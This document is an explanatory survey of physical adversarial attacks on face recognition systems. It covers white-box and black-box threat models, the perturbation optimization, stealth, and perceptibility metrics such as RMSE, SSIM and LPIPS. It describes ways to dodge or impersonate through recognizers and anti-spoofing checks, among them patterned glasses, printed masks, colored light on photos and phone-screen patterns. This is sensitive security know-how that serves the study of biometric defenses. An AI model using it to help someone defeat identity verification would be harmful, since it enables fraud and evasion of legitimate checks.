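# The visibility of physical adversarial attacks on face recognition under white-box and black-box threat models

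## Face recognition, adversarial perturbations and what an attacker may know

Face recognition systems identify people in images or check that a person is who they claim to be. Phones use them to unlock, banks to admit customers, and border agencies and police forces to search databases. A neural network, called the recognizer, does the recognition. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two research groups independently worked out in 2013 how to compute adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that make a trained model err. In 2016 *Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, used a perturbation worn on the face instead of one made in the image file. Three of the researchers wore eyeglass frames printed with a color pattern, and recognizers that normally identified them failed to do so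 or identified them as someone else.

A physical adversarial attack on face recognition must make the recognizer err, ideally without people nearby noticing anything odd. How well an attacker can do both may depend on how much they know about the recognizer.

### From the camera to a match

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, divide a typical system into a camera, a pre-processing stage and a recognizer. A detector first has to find the face in the frame. A face that the detector misses never reaches the recognizer, so hiding from the detector is a separate kind of attack. Software then aligns the face by rotating, shifting and scaling the crop until the features sit in standard positions. In the system that Sharif and colleagues attacked, the aligned image was 224 by 224 pixels.

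The recognizer turns the aligned image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. According to Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) in *Face De-Identification*, training aims to place images of the same person close together and images of different people far apart. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. It is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles.

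A phone or a passport gate checks whether two images show the same person, and accepts the match if the distance between their embeddings falls below a threshold (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*). The operator sets the threshold, which can be very strict. NIST's ongoing test of one-to-one algorithms uses a default false match rate of 0.000001, or one wrong match per million comparisons of different people. At that setting, a mid-ranked algorithm from the company Iris ID failed to match 1.08% of pairs of images of the same person in one category of border images, the trade news site Biometric Update reported in March 2026.

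Other systems search for one face among many enrolled identities, as in the airport settings that NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) examined. These searches may have no threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) distinguishes investigation, where the threshold is zero and a person reviews a list of the best candidates, however weak, from identification, where a candidate has to clear a threshold above zero.

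Sharif and colleagues used a simpler design, a classifier that gives each person in a fixed set a probability and names the most probable one. The operator can add a threshold to this design too, but it also rejects some correct matches. With ten enrolled people, a threshold of 0.85 stopped all false acceptances and kept 92.31% of correct ones. With 143 people, eliminating false acceptances would have reduced correct acceptances to 41.42%, making the system unusable, so they chose a threshold that allowed a few false acceptances.

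### Dodging and impersonation

Attackers who are dodging want only to avoid being recognized as themselves, while those attempting impersonation want to be recognized as a specific other person. Impersonation is usually harder because the attacker has to reach one particular region of the space of faces, possibly beyond several others, whereas a dodger only has to leave one region and can end up anywhere else.

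Dodging and impersonation succeed about equally often when the attacker may alter every pixel of the face. Sharif and colleagues succeeded in every such digital attempt at both, and *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) reports ten successes in ten trials for each. When the attacker may alter only eyeglass frames, impersonation becomes less reliable than dodging. In digital images, Sharif and colleagues still dodged every time, but against a recognizer trained on 2,622 celebrities they impersonated the chosen target in only 91.67% of attempts. They suspected that some attempts failed because other identities lay between the attacker and the target. When people wore real frames in front of a camera, each wearer dodged in at least 80% of images, while impersonation succeeded in 16% to 100% of images, depending on the wearer and target. The success rates of the two weakest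 impersonations fell to zero once the system applied a threshold for accepting a match. This is expected, since a strict threshold makes impersonation harder, while a dodger needs a smaller change to make the system refuse the match.

A classifier that names one person cannot name the attacker if it names somebody else, but a system that compares distances with a threshold can match one image to two identities if the image lies close enough to both. Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens with digital impersonation perturbations computed on a surrogate model, a recognizer that the attacker knows and uses in place of the unknown target. On the surrogate, 99.2% of the images also escaped a match with the attacker. On two recognizers that the attack had not used, 18.2% and 2.2% did, although on average 25.6% of the images passed for the victim there. The perturbations were not designed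 for dodging, so the low figures do not show that dodging is harder than impersonation. They do show that an attacker who wants to impersonate someone and also stay unidentified has to aim for both.

### The basic optimization

How does anyone find a perturbation that works? Sharif and colleagues start from a formulation they credit to Szegedy and colleagues, one of the two groups of 2013. Choose the perturbation r that minimizes

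|f(x + r) − h_t| + κ|r|

while every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1, the range of valid pixel values. Here x is the original image and r is the change to it, pixel by pixel. The function f is the recognizer, in this case a classifier whose output is a list of N probabilities, one for each identity it knows. The symbol h_t stands for the output the attacker would like to see: a list with 1 in the place of the target identity t and 0 everywhere else. The bars denote a norm, a measure of size, usually the ordinary Euclidean length. And κ is a constant that the attacker sets.

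Suppose a recognizer distinguishes three people and assigns the attacker's unaltered face probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The attacker is the first person and wants to be recognized as the second, so h_t is (0, 1, 0) and the first term is about 1.29. A perturbation that shifts the probabilities to 0.05, 0.93 and 0.02 reduces that term to about 0.09, and the recognizer now identifies the attacker as the second person. For dodging, the attacker instead pushes the output away from their own identity. Against a recognizer that compares embeddings, Zhou and colleagues do the same with distances, pulling the embedding toward the victim's for impersonation or pushing it away from the attacker's for dodging.

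The first term doesn't restrict how the image looks, so with κ at zero the search could repaint the whole face. Only the second term limits how visible the perturbation is, by penalizing changes to the image with a weight of κ. Raising κ makes perturbations fainter but less likely to work. Many later attacks use a hard cap instead. Zhou and colleagues, for example, let no pixel value change by more than 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Both methods control the size of the change in pixel values, which is only a stand-in for what a human observer would notice.

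The formula also suggests that an attacker who knows more about the recognizer may be able to make a less visible change. That knowledge can improve the search for r, and a better search may find a smaller r that still deceives the recognizer.

### What a gradient is, and who can compute it

Raising one color value of one pixel very slightly makes the quantity to be minimized go up or down a little. The ratio of this change to the change in the color value shows how much that value matters and which way the attacker should move it. The gradient is the list of these ratios, one for each color value in the image. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three color channels, the gradient has 150,528 numbers.

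Once the attacker has the gradient g, they replace r with r − αg, where α is a small step size, then compute a new gradient and repeat. This procedure, called gradient descent, is guaranteed to reach the best solution only for functions with certain shapes, which neural networks don't have, but in practice it tends to find a good enough one. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues needed about 53 seconds on a laptop for one step over about 30 photographs, and about four and a half hours for a full run of 300 steps.

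The standard way to compute g is back-propagation, which works backward from the network's output to its input, multiplying by each layer's parameters. An attacker who lacks the target's parameters therefore cannot use it on the target. They can instead compute the exact gradient of a surrogate model, which is a different function, or estimate the target's gradient from its responses to queries. Estimating the gradient by changing one input value at a time would take about 150,000 queries for a single step. More efficient methods need far fewer queries but still produce only an estimate.

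An attacker with full knowledge of a system may still lack a usable gradient. The face detector that Sharif and colleagues attacked was open source, but it relied on yes-or-no tests, whose output does not change smoothly with the input. They had to substitute a smooth approximation before they could use gradient descent.

### Grades of knowledge

Between full access and none lie several intermediate positions, and the label "black-box" covers more than one of them.

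| Grade | What the attacker has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The recognizer's architecture and parameters, and so its gradients | A system built on a published model |
| Partial knowledge, or gray-box | Some of the internals or data: the architecture without the parameters, or data similar to the training data | A known type of network with privately trained parameters |
| Black-box with confidence scores | No internals; each query returns scores, for all identities or for the top few | The commercial service Face++ in 2016, which returned its three best candidates with scores |
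| Black-box with decisions only | No internals; each query returns a name, or "match" or "no match" | A login that opens or stays shut |
| Black-box without queries | No internals, and no answers before the real attempt | A surveillance camera whose results the attacker never sees |

NIST's definition of white-box knowledge includes the training data. Sharif and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters, which is enough to compute gradients. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, but it argues for studying white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

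Attackers' knowledge varies in more ways than the table shows. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and needed four dimensions to sort them: whether the attacker can query the target, how much each answer reveals, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's initial data. A limit on queries can matter as much as the content of the answers, and an attacker may send fewer queries to avoid raising suspicion. At the other extreme, an attacker might have a copy of the model in an encrypted enclave on their own hardware and be able to query it without limit, but not see its parameters.

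More information does not automatically lead to a better attack. Suya and colleagues adapted existing methods to the case where the target returns only its top few scores. The adapted attacks beat every earlier attack in that setting but did worse than attacks that see only the final label. Having scores cannot put an attacker at a disadvantage, since the attacker can ignore them. The label-only attacks did better because researchers have put far more work into that case. Any comparison of white-box and black-box results has the same risk of reflecting how well developed the methods are as well as how much the attacker's knowledge helps.

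### Digital and physical, and who is looking

To apply a digital perturbation, an attacker needs access to the image file between the camera and the recognizer. Wang and colleagues write the perturbed image as x + δ, where δ may make small changes across the whole image. For a physical perturbation they write (1 − M)·x + M·p, where M is a mask that equals 1 where the carrier sits (the frames, the sticker, the patch of light) and 0 elsewhere, and p is the pattern on the carrier. A physical perturbation can change only the area the carrier covers, which was about 6.5% of the aligned image for the eyeglass frames of 2016. The pattern must also still work after being printed or projected and then photographed, under lighting and at an angle that the attacker may not control. Physical perturbations therefore tend to be plainly visible, and their designers rely on the carrier passing for an everyday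 object.

Whether an attack goes unnoticed depends on who is looking. Sharif and colleagues wanted attacks that neither a person at the scene nor someone watching the camera feed would notice. A bystander sees the object itself, close up and from changing angles, while a guard at a screen sees what the camera captures, perhaps as one small picture among many. The camera image can also include infrared light, which the bystander can't see. Many systems also check automatically for signs that the camera is facing a photograph or a mask, and Sharif and colleagues thought that such checks would largely defeat the cruder impersonations of their day.

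Some settings, such as remote identity verification, have no bystander who might notice an attack. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me, which several US states used to screen benefit claims, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification, according to NIST. Some of these people wore masks, and others held up pictures or videos of someone else. US prosecutors later described a man in New Jersey who used various wigs to get fake driver's licenses past the same service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Wearing a wig requires neither the model's gradients nor queries to it, and anyone who saw him would have seen ordinary hair.

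## What "imperceptible" means for something worn or shone on a face

A change to a face can avoid suspicion because people can't see it or because, like a wig, it is visible but looks ordinary. Sharif and colleagues allowed for both in defining the attacks they sought. The physical changes had to be "either imperceptible to humans or, if perceptible, seem natural", and nothing about them could suggest an attack.

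That definition contains two alternative tests. A change is imperceptible if people can't tell the altered face from the unaltered one, and it seems natural if it fits what they expect to see on a face in that place. Researchers also call an attack stealthy when the wearer could explain it away, or when it uses light that only the camera picks up. "Stealthy" can therefore refer to four properties, and an attack can have any of them without the others.

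### Four kinds of stealth

An imperceptible change is one that a human observer cannot detect. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe a strict version, in which the attacker is given an ordinary example and a human must be unable to detect any change made to it. They prefer the word "indistinguishable", because the observer is comparing two things, and they allow for degrees, since some attacks may benefit from being harder to distinguish even if a human still can. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024) models the observer as a distinguisher D, a function that assigns every image a 0 or a 1, and assumes that D has roughly human abilities.

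An altered image file can be compared with its original, but a guard at a gate often has never met the person and so has no unaltered face to compare with the one in front of them. Gilmer and colleagues argue similarly that an undisguised face counts as a starting point only if the defender saw it before the disguise went on. Sharif and colleagues also thought it likely impossible to alter a real face as precisely as their faintest digital changes required.

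For most things worn on a face, the useful standard is whether they are inconspicuous, meaning visible but ordinary. Gilmer and colleagues have a similar category, the "non-suspicious input", in which the attacker may present anything that looks to a human like a real input. An attacker could wear a mask to look like anybody, as long as the defender doesn't notice the mask.

Deniability matters once someone has noticed something odd. Sharif and colleagues imagine a person who wants to keep merchants from tracking her with face recognition. If the system fails to recognize her, she can plausibly blame error or chance. The wearer of an odd pair of glasses can say she likes them. How believable such an explanation is depends partly on what the system reports. Sharif and colleagues point out that at an airport checkpoint, where the system compares faces with those of expected passengers, a wrong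 name might raise more suspicion than a face the software never detected.

The fourth property applies to attacks that use light outside the visible range. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes an attack that shines infrared light on the face. Someone watching the camera feed might notice the attack, but the paper claims that people nearby cannot observe it at all, because the light is invisible and the device is small.

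An experiment by Sharif and colleagues shows that an attack can need smaller pixel changes yet alter a person's appearance more. They were trying to hide faces from a face detector in digital images. Changing only the pixels of the face worked on 19 of 20 photographs, but the average change per pixel, summed over the three color channels, was 16.06, which they considered noticeable. They then added accessories to the photographs before altering any pixels. These included eyeglasses, a blond wig, bright contact lenses, a winter hat and eye black, the dark grease that athletes wear under their eyes. The attack now worked on all 20, and the average pixel change still needed fell to 3.01. To a guard, though, the person would have looked more different than before, and whether that raised suspicion would have depended on how unusual a winter hat or a blond wig was that day.

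### The same object in different places

Sharif and colleagues chose glasses partly because people commonly wear them, and the shape resembled a style on sale as "geek" frames. The colored pattern on them is more unusual. A receptionist at an office entrance would see it clearly at arm's length, but on a guard's monitor the glasses may just look dark-rimmed. One of the three wearers could not dodge one of the recognizers with the standard frames, which covered about 6% of the aligned image, and succeeded only with larger ones that covered 10%. The researchers conceded that the larger frames were more conspicuous.

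They did not test how people reacted to either pair. They called inconspicuousness subjective and wrote that only studies with human subjects could measure it adequately. Five years later, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, listed the same glasses among the attacks that make a person stand out in a crowd, along with projected light, makeup and a sticker on a hat. The two teams disagreed about whether the glasses were inconspicuous, and neither based its judgment on asking observers.

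Zolfi and colleagues computed a single pattern meant to work for any wearer, printed it on a fabric face mask and tested it with a surveillance camera setup. The system identified 3.34% of the participants who wore this mask, compared with at least 83.34% of those who wore other masks. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, 15 men and 15 women took part, so the lower figure amounts to one person. The survey describes the mask design as "enhancing the stealthiness of the attack", which can only refer to how common masks had become, because the mask itself is plainly visible.

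That kind of stealth depends on when the mask is worn. A masked traveler in a European or American airport would have attracted glances in 2019, whereas by 2021 an unmasked one might have. Masks have since become less common in many places and now draw more attention than they did at the height of the pandemic, though most people can still think of an innocent reason for wearing one. The pattern on the mask came out looking like the lower half of a human face, which the researchers regarded as an advantage because it continues the contour of the wearer's own. But a person standing next to the wearer might find a mask with a printed mouth stranger than a plain blue one. An officer at a passport desk can also ask a traveler to take the mask off, however ordinary it looks.

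Heavy anti-surveillance makeup is the opposite case. The artist Adam Harvey designed CV Dazzle, a style of bold face paint and asymmetric hair, to keep software from detecting and recognizing faces. He described it as camouflage to computers and decoration to humans. Robinson Meyer, a journalist at *The Atlantic*, wore it around Washington in 2014 and became the center of attention, according to New Hampshire's public radio, NHPR. Meyer concluded that what hides a face from computers makes it "glaringly obvious to other humans" (quoted in One Foot Tsunami, *CV Dazzle*, 2014). It was harder to find out whether the makeup had hidden him from any camera.

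Makeup like this is conspicuous on a weekday street, but it is deniable, because people do paint their faces for fun. At a music festival it could be inconspicuous as well. Sharif and colleagues expected that in a bank it would draw the attention of bystanders and perhaps of the police, who can respond to visibly odd behavior without face recognition.

A face lit with infrared light looks ordinary to a bystander, but a guard's monitor may show patches of light on it with no visible source in the room. A search would then add to the suspicion, since few people carry infrared lamps near their faces. Sharif and colleagues described an earlier pair of infrared glasses, built to keep cameras from detecting a face, as "neither inconspicuous nor deniable".

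### When nobody is watching

All of this assumes a human observer, and many face recognition systems work without one. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* that it may no longer matter whether people can see the perturbation at an unattended door. Gilmer and colleagues had already complained that research on defenses mostly studied abstract games unconnected to any particular security problem. In one of their real examples, a pirate alters the stream of a boxing match to get past a copyright filter. The viewers can see the alterations but don't mind, because they want to watch the fight.

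AdvColor, an attack by Cao and colleagues, makes no attempt to deceive people. The attacker presents a printed photograph of the victim under colored light, and a guard at the door would see both the paper and the lamp. The attack's main obstacle is anti-spoofing, the automatic check for photographs, screens and masks. Anti-spoofing partly replaces a guard at an unattended door, but it responds to different features of the scene. Under normal light, the anti-spoofing model in the experiment accepted 7% of the printed photos. Under colored light, with the most favorable arrangement of lamp and camera, it accepted 96%. The researchers report an 88% success rate against the full pipeline, which also checks image quality and matches the face to the victim. They call this the overall rate, although their formal definition counts only photos that had already passed the earlier checks.

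Ignoring human observers made the search much easier. AdvColor is a black-box attack that uses only the model's accept-or-reject decisions and searches over just three numbers, the strengths of red, green and blue. In a digital test against the anti-spoofing model alone, it needed 34 queries on average. Cao and colleagues also removed the usual limits on visible change from four competing methods, and the best of these needed 189. So the advantage came from the simplicity of the color change as well as its visibility. Finding a color that still worked when lighting and angle varied took about 24,000 queries.

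The attack did much worse against commercial products. Cao and colleagues submitted 500 photos, taken under randomly chosen colors, to anti-spoofing models from two companies, which accepted 10.6% and 3.2% of them. The researchers had too little access to fit the colors to these models, so the figures may understate what a persistent attacker could do. But the products also had checks that the research model lacked, such as requiring the picture to include the area around the face, which brought the edges of the paper into view.

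To find out how much visibility matters in practice, Cao and colleagues surveyed people working in industry in the United States, China and Australia, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They report 40 respondents in the text, but their table of ages and positions adds up to 50. Some of their percentages, such as 96%, correspond to a whole number of people out of 50 but not out of 40. The table lists 39 algorithm or testing engineers, seven project or product managers, three general managers or deputies, and one other. All respondents said they knew at least something about adversarial attacks.

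The respondents looked at examples of "restricted" attacks, which make tiny changes to pixel values, and "unrestricted" ones, including patches, projected light, color changes and AdvColor. Each example came with a description and success rates. Asked which type could do more harm in the real world, 78% chose unrestricted attacks, and 98% thought these were easier to carry out. Respondents also scored how perceptible each attack was, from 1 to 10, and considered the three most perceptible attacks the most harmful. When asked what makes an attack threatening, all of them named cheap equipment, and more than 90% named simple equipment and the ability to produce attacks in bulk.

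These answers support the claim that cheap, crude attacks worry practitioners, but they are weaker evidence that visibility is no disadvantage to an attacker. Tiny pixel changes are very hard to carry out in front of a camera, so a respondent could rank them low for that reason alone, regardless of how hard they are to see. The survey had no question comparing a conspicuous object with an ordinary-looking one at the same price and success rate, which would have been a fairer test. More than half the respondents, including all the managers, also warned against underestimating restricted attacks. Half said that customers had already reported problems, but the paper describes these as perceptible attacks in one place and as adversarial attacks in general in another.

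Two attacks from 2026 are also barely disguised from people. *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, DiPA, in which a person holds a phone near the mouth with a computed pattern on its screen. Five volunteers each tried five patterns five times in front of a commercial face recognition camera whose internals the researchers did not know. Two versions of DiPA avoided recognition in 48% and 56% of trials. Patterns from three earlier methods, shown on the same phone, did so in 24% to 28% of trials, and the best of these was the face-mask pattern of Zolfi and colleagues.

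The two versions of DiPA differ in how smooth their patterns are, which bears on stealth. Sharif and colleagues had favored patterns with gradual color changes, partly because cameras capture them more accurately and partly because they are easier to deny. Leonenkova and colleagues argued that smoothness matters less on a screen and dropped it from their main version. The smooth version still did better on the real camera, although with five volunteers the difference could be chance. The paper does not claim that bystanders would overlook the phone. People do hold phones near their mouths to record messages, but usually with the screen facing themselves.

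*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) adapts a nineteenth-century theater trick. A sheet of glass in front of the camera reflects another person's face from a screen, so the image blends two faces. Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested five open-source recognizers at a threshold that wrongly matches 1 in 20 pairs of different people. The recognizers matched between 0.55% and 32.75% of the attacked frames to somebody else. The higher figure overstates the attack's success at impersonation, because most of those frames matched an unrelated third person. At most 9.3% of frames matched the intended target. The threshold was also far looser than NIST's default.

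Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that three anti-spoofing models accepted about 80% to 96% of strongly attacked frames as live. However, they used no living subjects. The "attacker" was a face on a laptop screen, which anti-spoofing should reject. The models accepted about 90% to 95% of these faces with no reflection at all, so the high acceptance rates under attack are weak evidence about the reflection's effect. For two of the three models, acceptance fell as the reflection grew stronger. Fitzsimmons and Czajka write that the attacker looks "relatively normal, blurry, or obscured by a reflection", but they tested no human observers. A guard who can see the glass and the screen has more evidence than the face alone.

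### Guards, reviewers and recordings

Visible attacks can work at an unattended door, though there is little evidence from commercial systems. White-box knowledge of the recognizer can help an attacker avoid human notice only where someone may look at the person or the image, which is the case in more places than it might seem. Where nobody looks, that knowledge can still make the attack more likely to succeed or quicker to prepare.

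Staff watch many automated gates, and people review the results of investigative searches. A reviewer who opens the original photograph will see a phone in front of the subject's mouth even if the recognizer returned the wrong names. Attackers in these settings have to get past both the software and the person.

The camera at an unattended door may also record video. If something goes missing, staff can replay the footage, pause it, enlarge it and compare it with older pictures of the same employee, which is a harder test than a glance from a passing guard. Staff would notice a colored lamp or a paper face at once. Patterned glasses might pass a quick check, and Sharif and colleagues valued inconspicuous attacks partly because they resist "at least cursory investigation". An investigator who already knows about such glasses would be more suspicious of them. Even if staff work out the method,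 they may not be able to identify the attacker, because someone who holds up a photograph of a colleague may never show their own face to the camera.

Discovery also gives the defender a chance to respond. A guard who notices the lamp used in an AdvColor attack could switch it off. Gilmer and colleagues note that if an attacker's method stays fixed, the defender can collect examples of it and train a new model on them. Cao and colleagues tried a similar defense against AdvColor, training the anti-spoofing model on images under the most troublesome colors. In simulation, the attack's success rate against the full pipeline fell from 94% to 77%, and the attack needed more than 33,000 queries on average.

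## How visibility is measured

Researchers who claim an attack is hard to see usually support this with a number computed from two images, one with the perturbation and one without. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found that 27 of the 32 papers they reviewed used a norm of the pixel changes. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and the rest offered no evidence that the norm matched human vision. Asking people what they see takes more work, and their answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

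### Pixel measures

Suppose an image has M color values, each between 0 and 255, and the perturbation changes the i-th value by r_i. For a 224 by 224 color image, M is 150,528. The most common measures belong to one family, the Lp norms:

‖r‖_p = (|r_1|^p + |r_2|^p + … + |r_M|^p)^(1/p)

The L2 norm (p = 2) is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest change increasingly dominates the sum, and the limit is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. Researchers also use the term L0 norm for the number of values or pixels changed.

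The L2 norm tends to grow with the size of the image, so figures from images of different sizes aren't comparable. Root mean square error (RMSE) corrects for this:

RMSE = √((r_1² + r_2² + … + r_M²) / M) = ‖r‖_2 / √M

In *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, Li, Khalil and colleagues use RMSE for faces and say that the noise is easy to see above a value of 2. Many papers instead report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 20·log₁₀(255/RMSE). It gives the same information as RMSE, but a higher PSNR means the altered image is closer to the original.

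Two more measures suit things worn on the face. The share of the face covered is the number of pixels under the carrier divided by the number in the face, or in the whole aligned image, which gives a lower figure. Total variation measures how rough a pattern is:

TV(r) = Σ √((r_{i,j} − r_{i+1,j})² + (r_{i,j} − r_{i,j+1})²)

Here r_{i,j} is the change to the pixel in row i and column j, and the sum runs over all pixels and channels. The total is low when colors change gradually and high when there are speckles.

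Two changes to a 224 by 224 color image show how far these measures can differ. One attacker moves every value up or down by 2 at random. Another adds eyeglass frames that cover 6.5% of the pixels and change each value in those pixels by 100. For the frames, the mean squared change over the whole image is 0.065 × 100² = 650, so the root-mean-square change is about 25.5.

| Measure | Noise of ±2 everywhere | Frames changed by 100 |
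|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 776 | 9,892 |
| L∞ norm | 2 | 100 |
| RMSE | 2 | 25.5 |
| PSNR | 42 decibels | 20 decibels |
| Share of image covered | 100% | 6.5% |
| Total variation | about 514,000 | about 245,000 |

The total variation of the frames is calculated assuming a plain color and a thickness of about 8 pixels, so only the outline contributes. A computed pattern would increase the total variation.

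Measured by RMSE, the frames change the image almost 13 times as much as the noise does. Anyone can see the frames, but they may arouse less suspicion than faintly speckled skin because people wear glasses. Capping the RMSE also doesn't help an attacker find such frames. At an RMSE of 2, the frames could change each pixel value they cover by only about 8, which is too little to look like glasses.

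Each measure leaves out something an observer would notice. L2 and RMSE do not depend on where the changes are, so a spot on the eye counts the same as one in the background. L∞ is 100 whether one value or all of them change by 100. Coverage is the same for black frames and orange ones. Total variation is zero for a constant shift in color, so a uniform green tint over the face counts as perfectly smooth. No pixel measure reflects whether people ordinarily wear the item.

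### Measures modeled on vision

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of two images x and y. For each window, software computes

SSIM = [(2μ_xμ_y + C₁)/(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)] · [(2σ_xσ_y + C₂)/(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)] · [(σ_xy + C₃)/(σ_xσ_y + C₃)]

and then averages over the windows. The means μ stand for brightness and the standard deviations σ for contrast. The covariance σ_xy captures whether the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants C keep the fractions stable when a denominator is near zero. Identical images score 1. Structural dissimilarity (DSSIM) turns the score into a distance, usually as (1 − SSIM)/2.

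SSIM can distinguish between changes that have the same RMSE. For a patch of skin with a mean value of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, brightening every value by 10 gives an RMSE of 10 and, with the usual constants, an SSIM of about 0.995. Random noise of ±10 gives the same RMSE but lowers SSIM to about 0.52. This matches everyday experience, since a slightly brighter face looks normal and a grainy one doesn't.

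Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It compares the responses of a neural network to the two images:

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1/(H_l·W_l)) Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ^l_{hw} − ŷ^l_{0hw})‖₂²

Software feeds both images into a network trained on another task, such as naming objects. At layer l, the network produces a list of numbers for each position (h, w) on a grid of H_l by W_l. The software scales each list to length 1, which gives ŷ, and subtracts the list for one image from the list for the other. It multiplies the differences by weights w_l that Zhang and colleagues fitted to human judgments, squares the results and adds them up. It then averages over positions and sums over layers to get the distance between the images, which is 0 if they are identical.

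Unlike RMSE, LPIPS has no unit that a reader can picture, so a score needs a familiar comparison. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) provides two for an attack that may change each pixel value by at most 8. The attacked images had a mean LPIPS of 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the same images again as high-quality JPEG files and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. A minority of the attacked images showed visible changes on close inspection, and the paper does not claim that the changes are invisible. *RAID* (2025) contains attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. Its mean LPIPS rose from 0.09 to 0.40 as the maximum change to each pixel value increased from 8 to 32, and the paper likewise treats a low score only as evidence of low measured distortion.

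### How well the numbers predict what people see

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, concluded that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. The number of participants is 299 in the published abstract but 399 in the preprint, which is the source of the detailed results below.

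Two images don't need similar pixel values to look alike to people. Slightly shifting or rotating a 32-by-32-pixel picture of a dog or horse changes at least 3,010 of its 3,072 color values, but people still see the same animal.

The test of sufficiency used handwritten digits from MNIST and small photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR10. One group of participants labeled unaltered images, a second labeled images altered to mislead a neural network, and a third labeled images altered by about the same amount to mislead people as well.

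| Norm and size of change | Images | Correct, unaltered | Correct, altered against the network | Correct, altered against people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels on average | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6, with values scaled to 0–1 | CIFAR10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1, with values scaled to 0–1 | CIFAR10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A limit on the norm permits changes so noticeable that people name a different digit. But the CIFAR10 limits were loose. An L2 norm of 6 on these small images corresponds to an RMSE of about 28 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the researchers acknowledge that fooling people might be impossible under lower limits. The participants also named what was in the picture, which is a cruder test than asking whether anything looks altered, because a guard can correctly see a face and still find it odd.

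SSIM also gave a misleading result. Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a picture. The SSIM between the original and the swapped version was 0.95, while the SSIM between the original and a copy with added noise was 0.87. By this measure, the face-swapped picture was closer to the original than the noisy one was.

Sen and colleagues studied much smaller changes. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation step by step and stopped when a photograph of a panda, macaw or cat first looked different. The researchers kept only the answers of the 42 participants, out of 68, who passed every attention check. If a norm matched human vision, participants would stop at the same value of it for every perturbation. For the macaw, they noticed an adversarial pattern at a median L2 norm of about 1,049, but noticed a shift of every pixel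 value toward middle gray only at about 4,402. These figures correspond to an RMSE of about 2.0 and 8.5 for images of that size. The lower one fits the remark by Li and colleagues about noise on faces.

The position of the changes also mattered. On the cat, participants noticed changes to 288 red values around the eyes at a median strength of 37, but the same number of changes scattered at random had to reach 62. Lp norms don't reflect this difference because they ignore position. SSIM and a distance based on one network's last layer failed similar tests. The L3 norm came closest, though it still varied a good deal. Eyeglass frames sit in the region where participants noticed the weakest changes, so if the result carries over from cats to people, the frames are poorly placed to be imperceptible.

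In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected human scores for attacked images and reported that Lp norms don't correlate with them. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) compared two attacks on face images and found that people judged the images correctly 54% of the time for one and 71% for the other, although both attacks had the same average DSSIM of 0.033.

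LPIPS has a better record, with exceptions. Zhang and colleagues showed people an image patch and two distorted copies and asked which copy was closer. L2 agreed with 63.2% of the judgments and SSIM with 63.1%, while distances based on three standard networks agreed with 67% to 69%. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, so the networks closed about half the gap between the older measures and human agreement. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS correlated well with how visible several kinds of attack were. In *JLD* (2026), which compared distorted photographs, LPIPS agreed with people only slightly more often than PSNR did (82.9% against 81.2% of cases), while DISTS, a newer learned measure, reached 93.0%. The test left out pairs that people had rated about equally, which raised all three percentages.

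An attacker can also exploit the measure itself. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that changes people don't see can reverse which of two images a metric rates as closer to a third. *Anti-I2V* (2026), which presents a method for altering photographs to protect them from AI video generators, argues that SSIM and PSNR exaggerate the visibility of subtle color shifts because they work on red, green and blue values. This is plausible, but the paper's own method had the lowest SSIM of the six it compared, so the claim needs support from human observers.

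### Asking people

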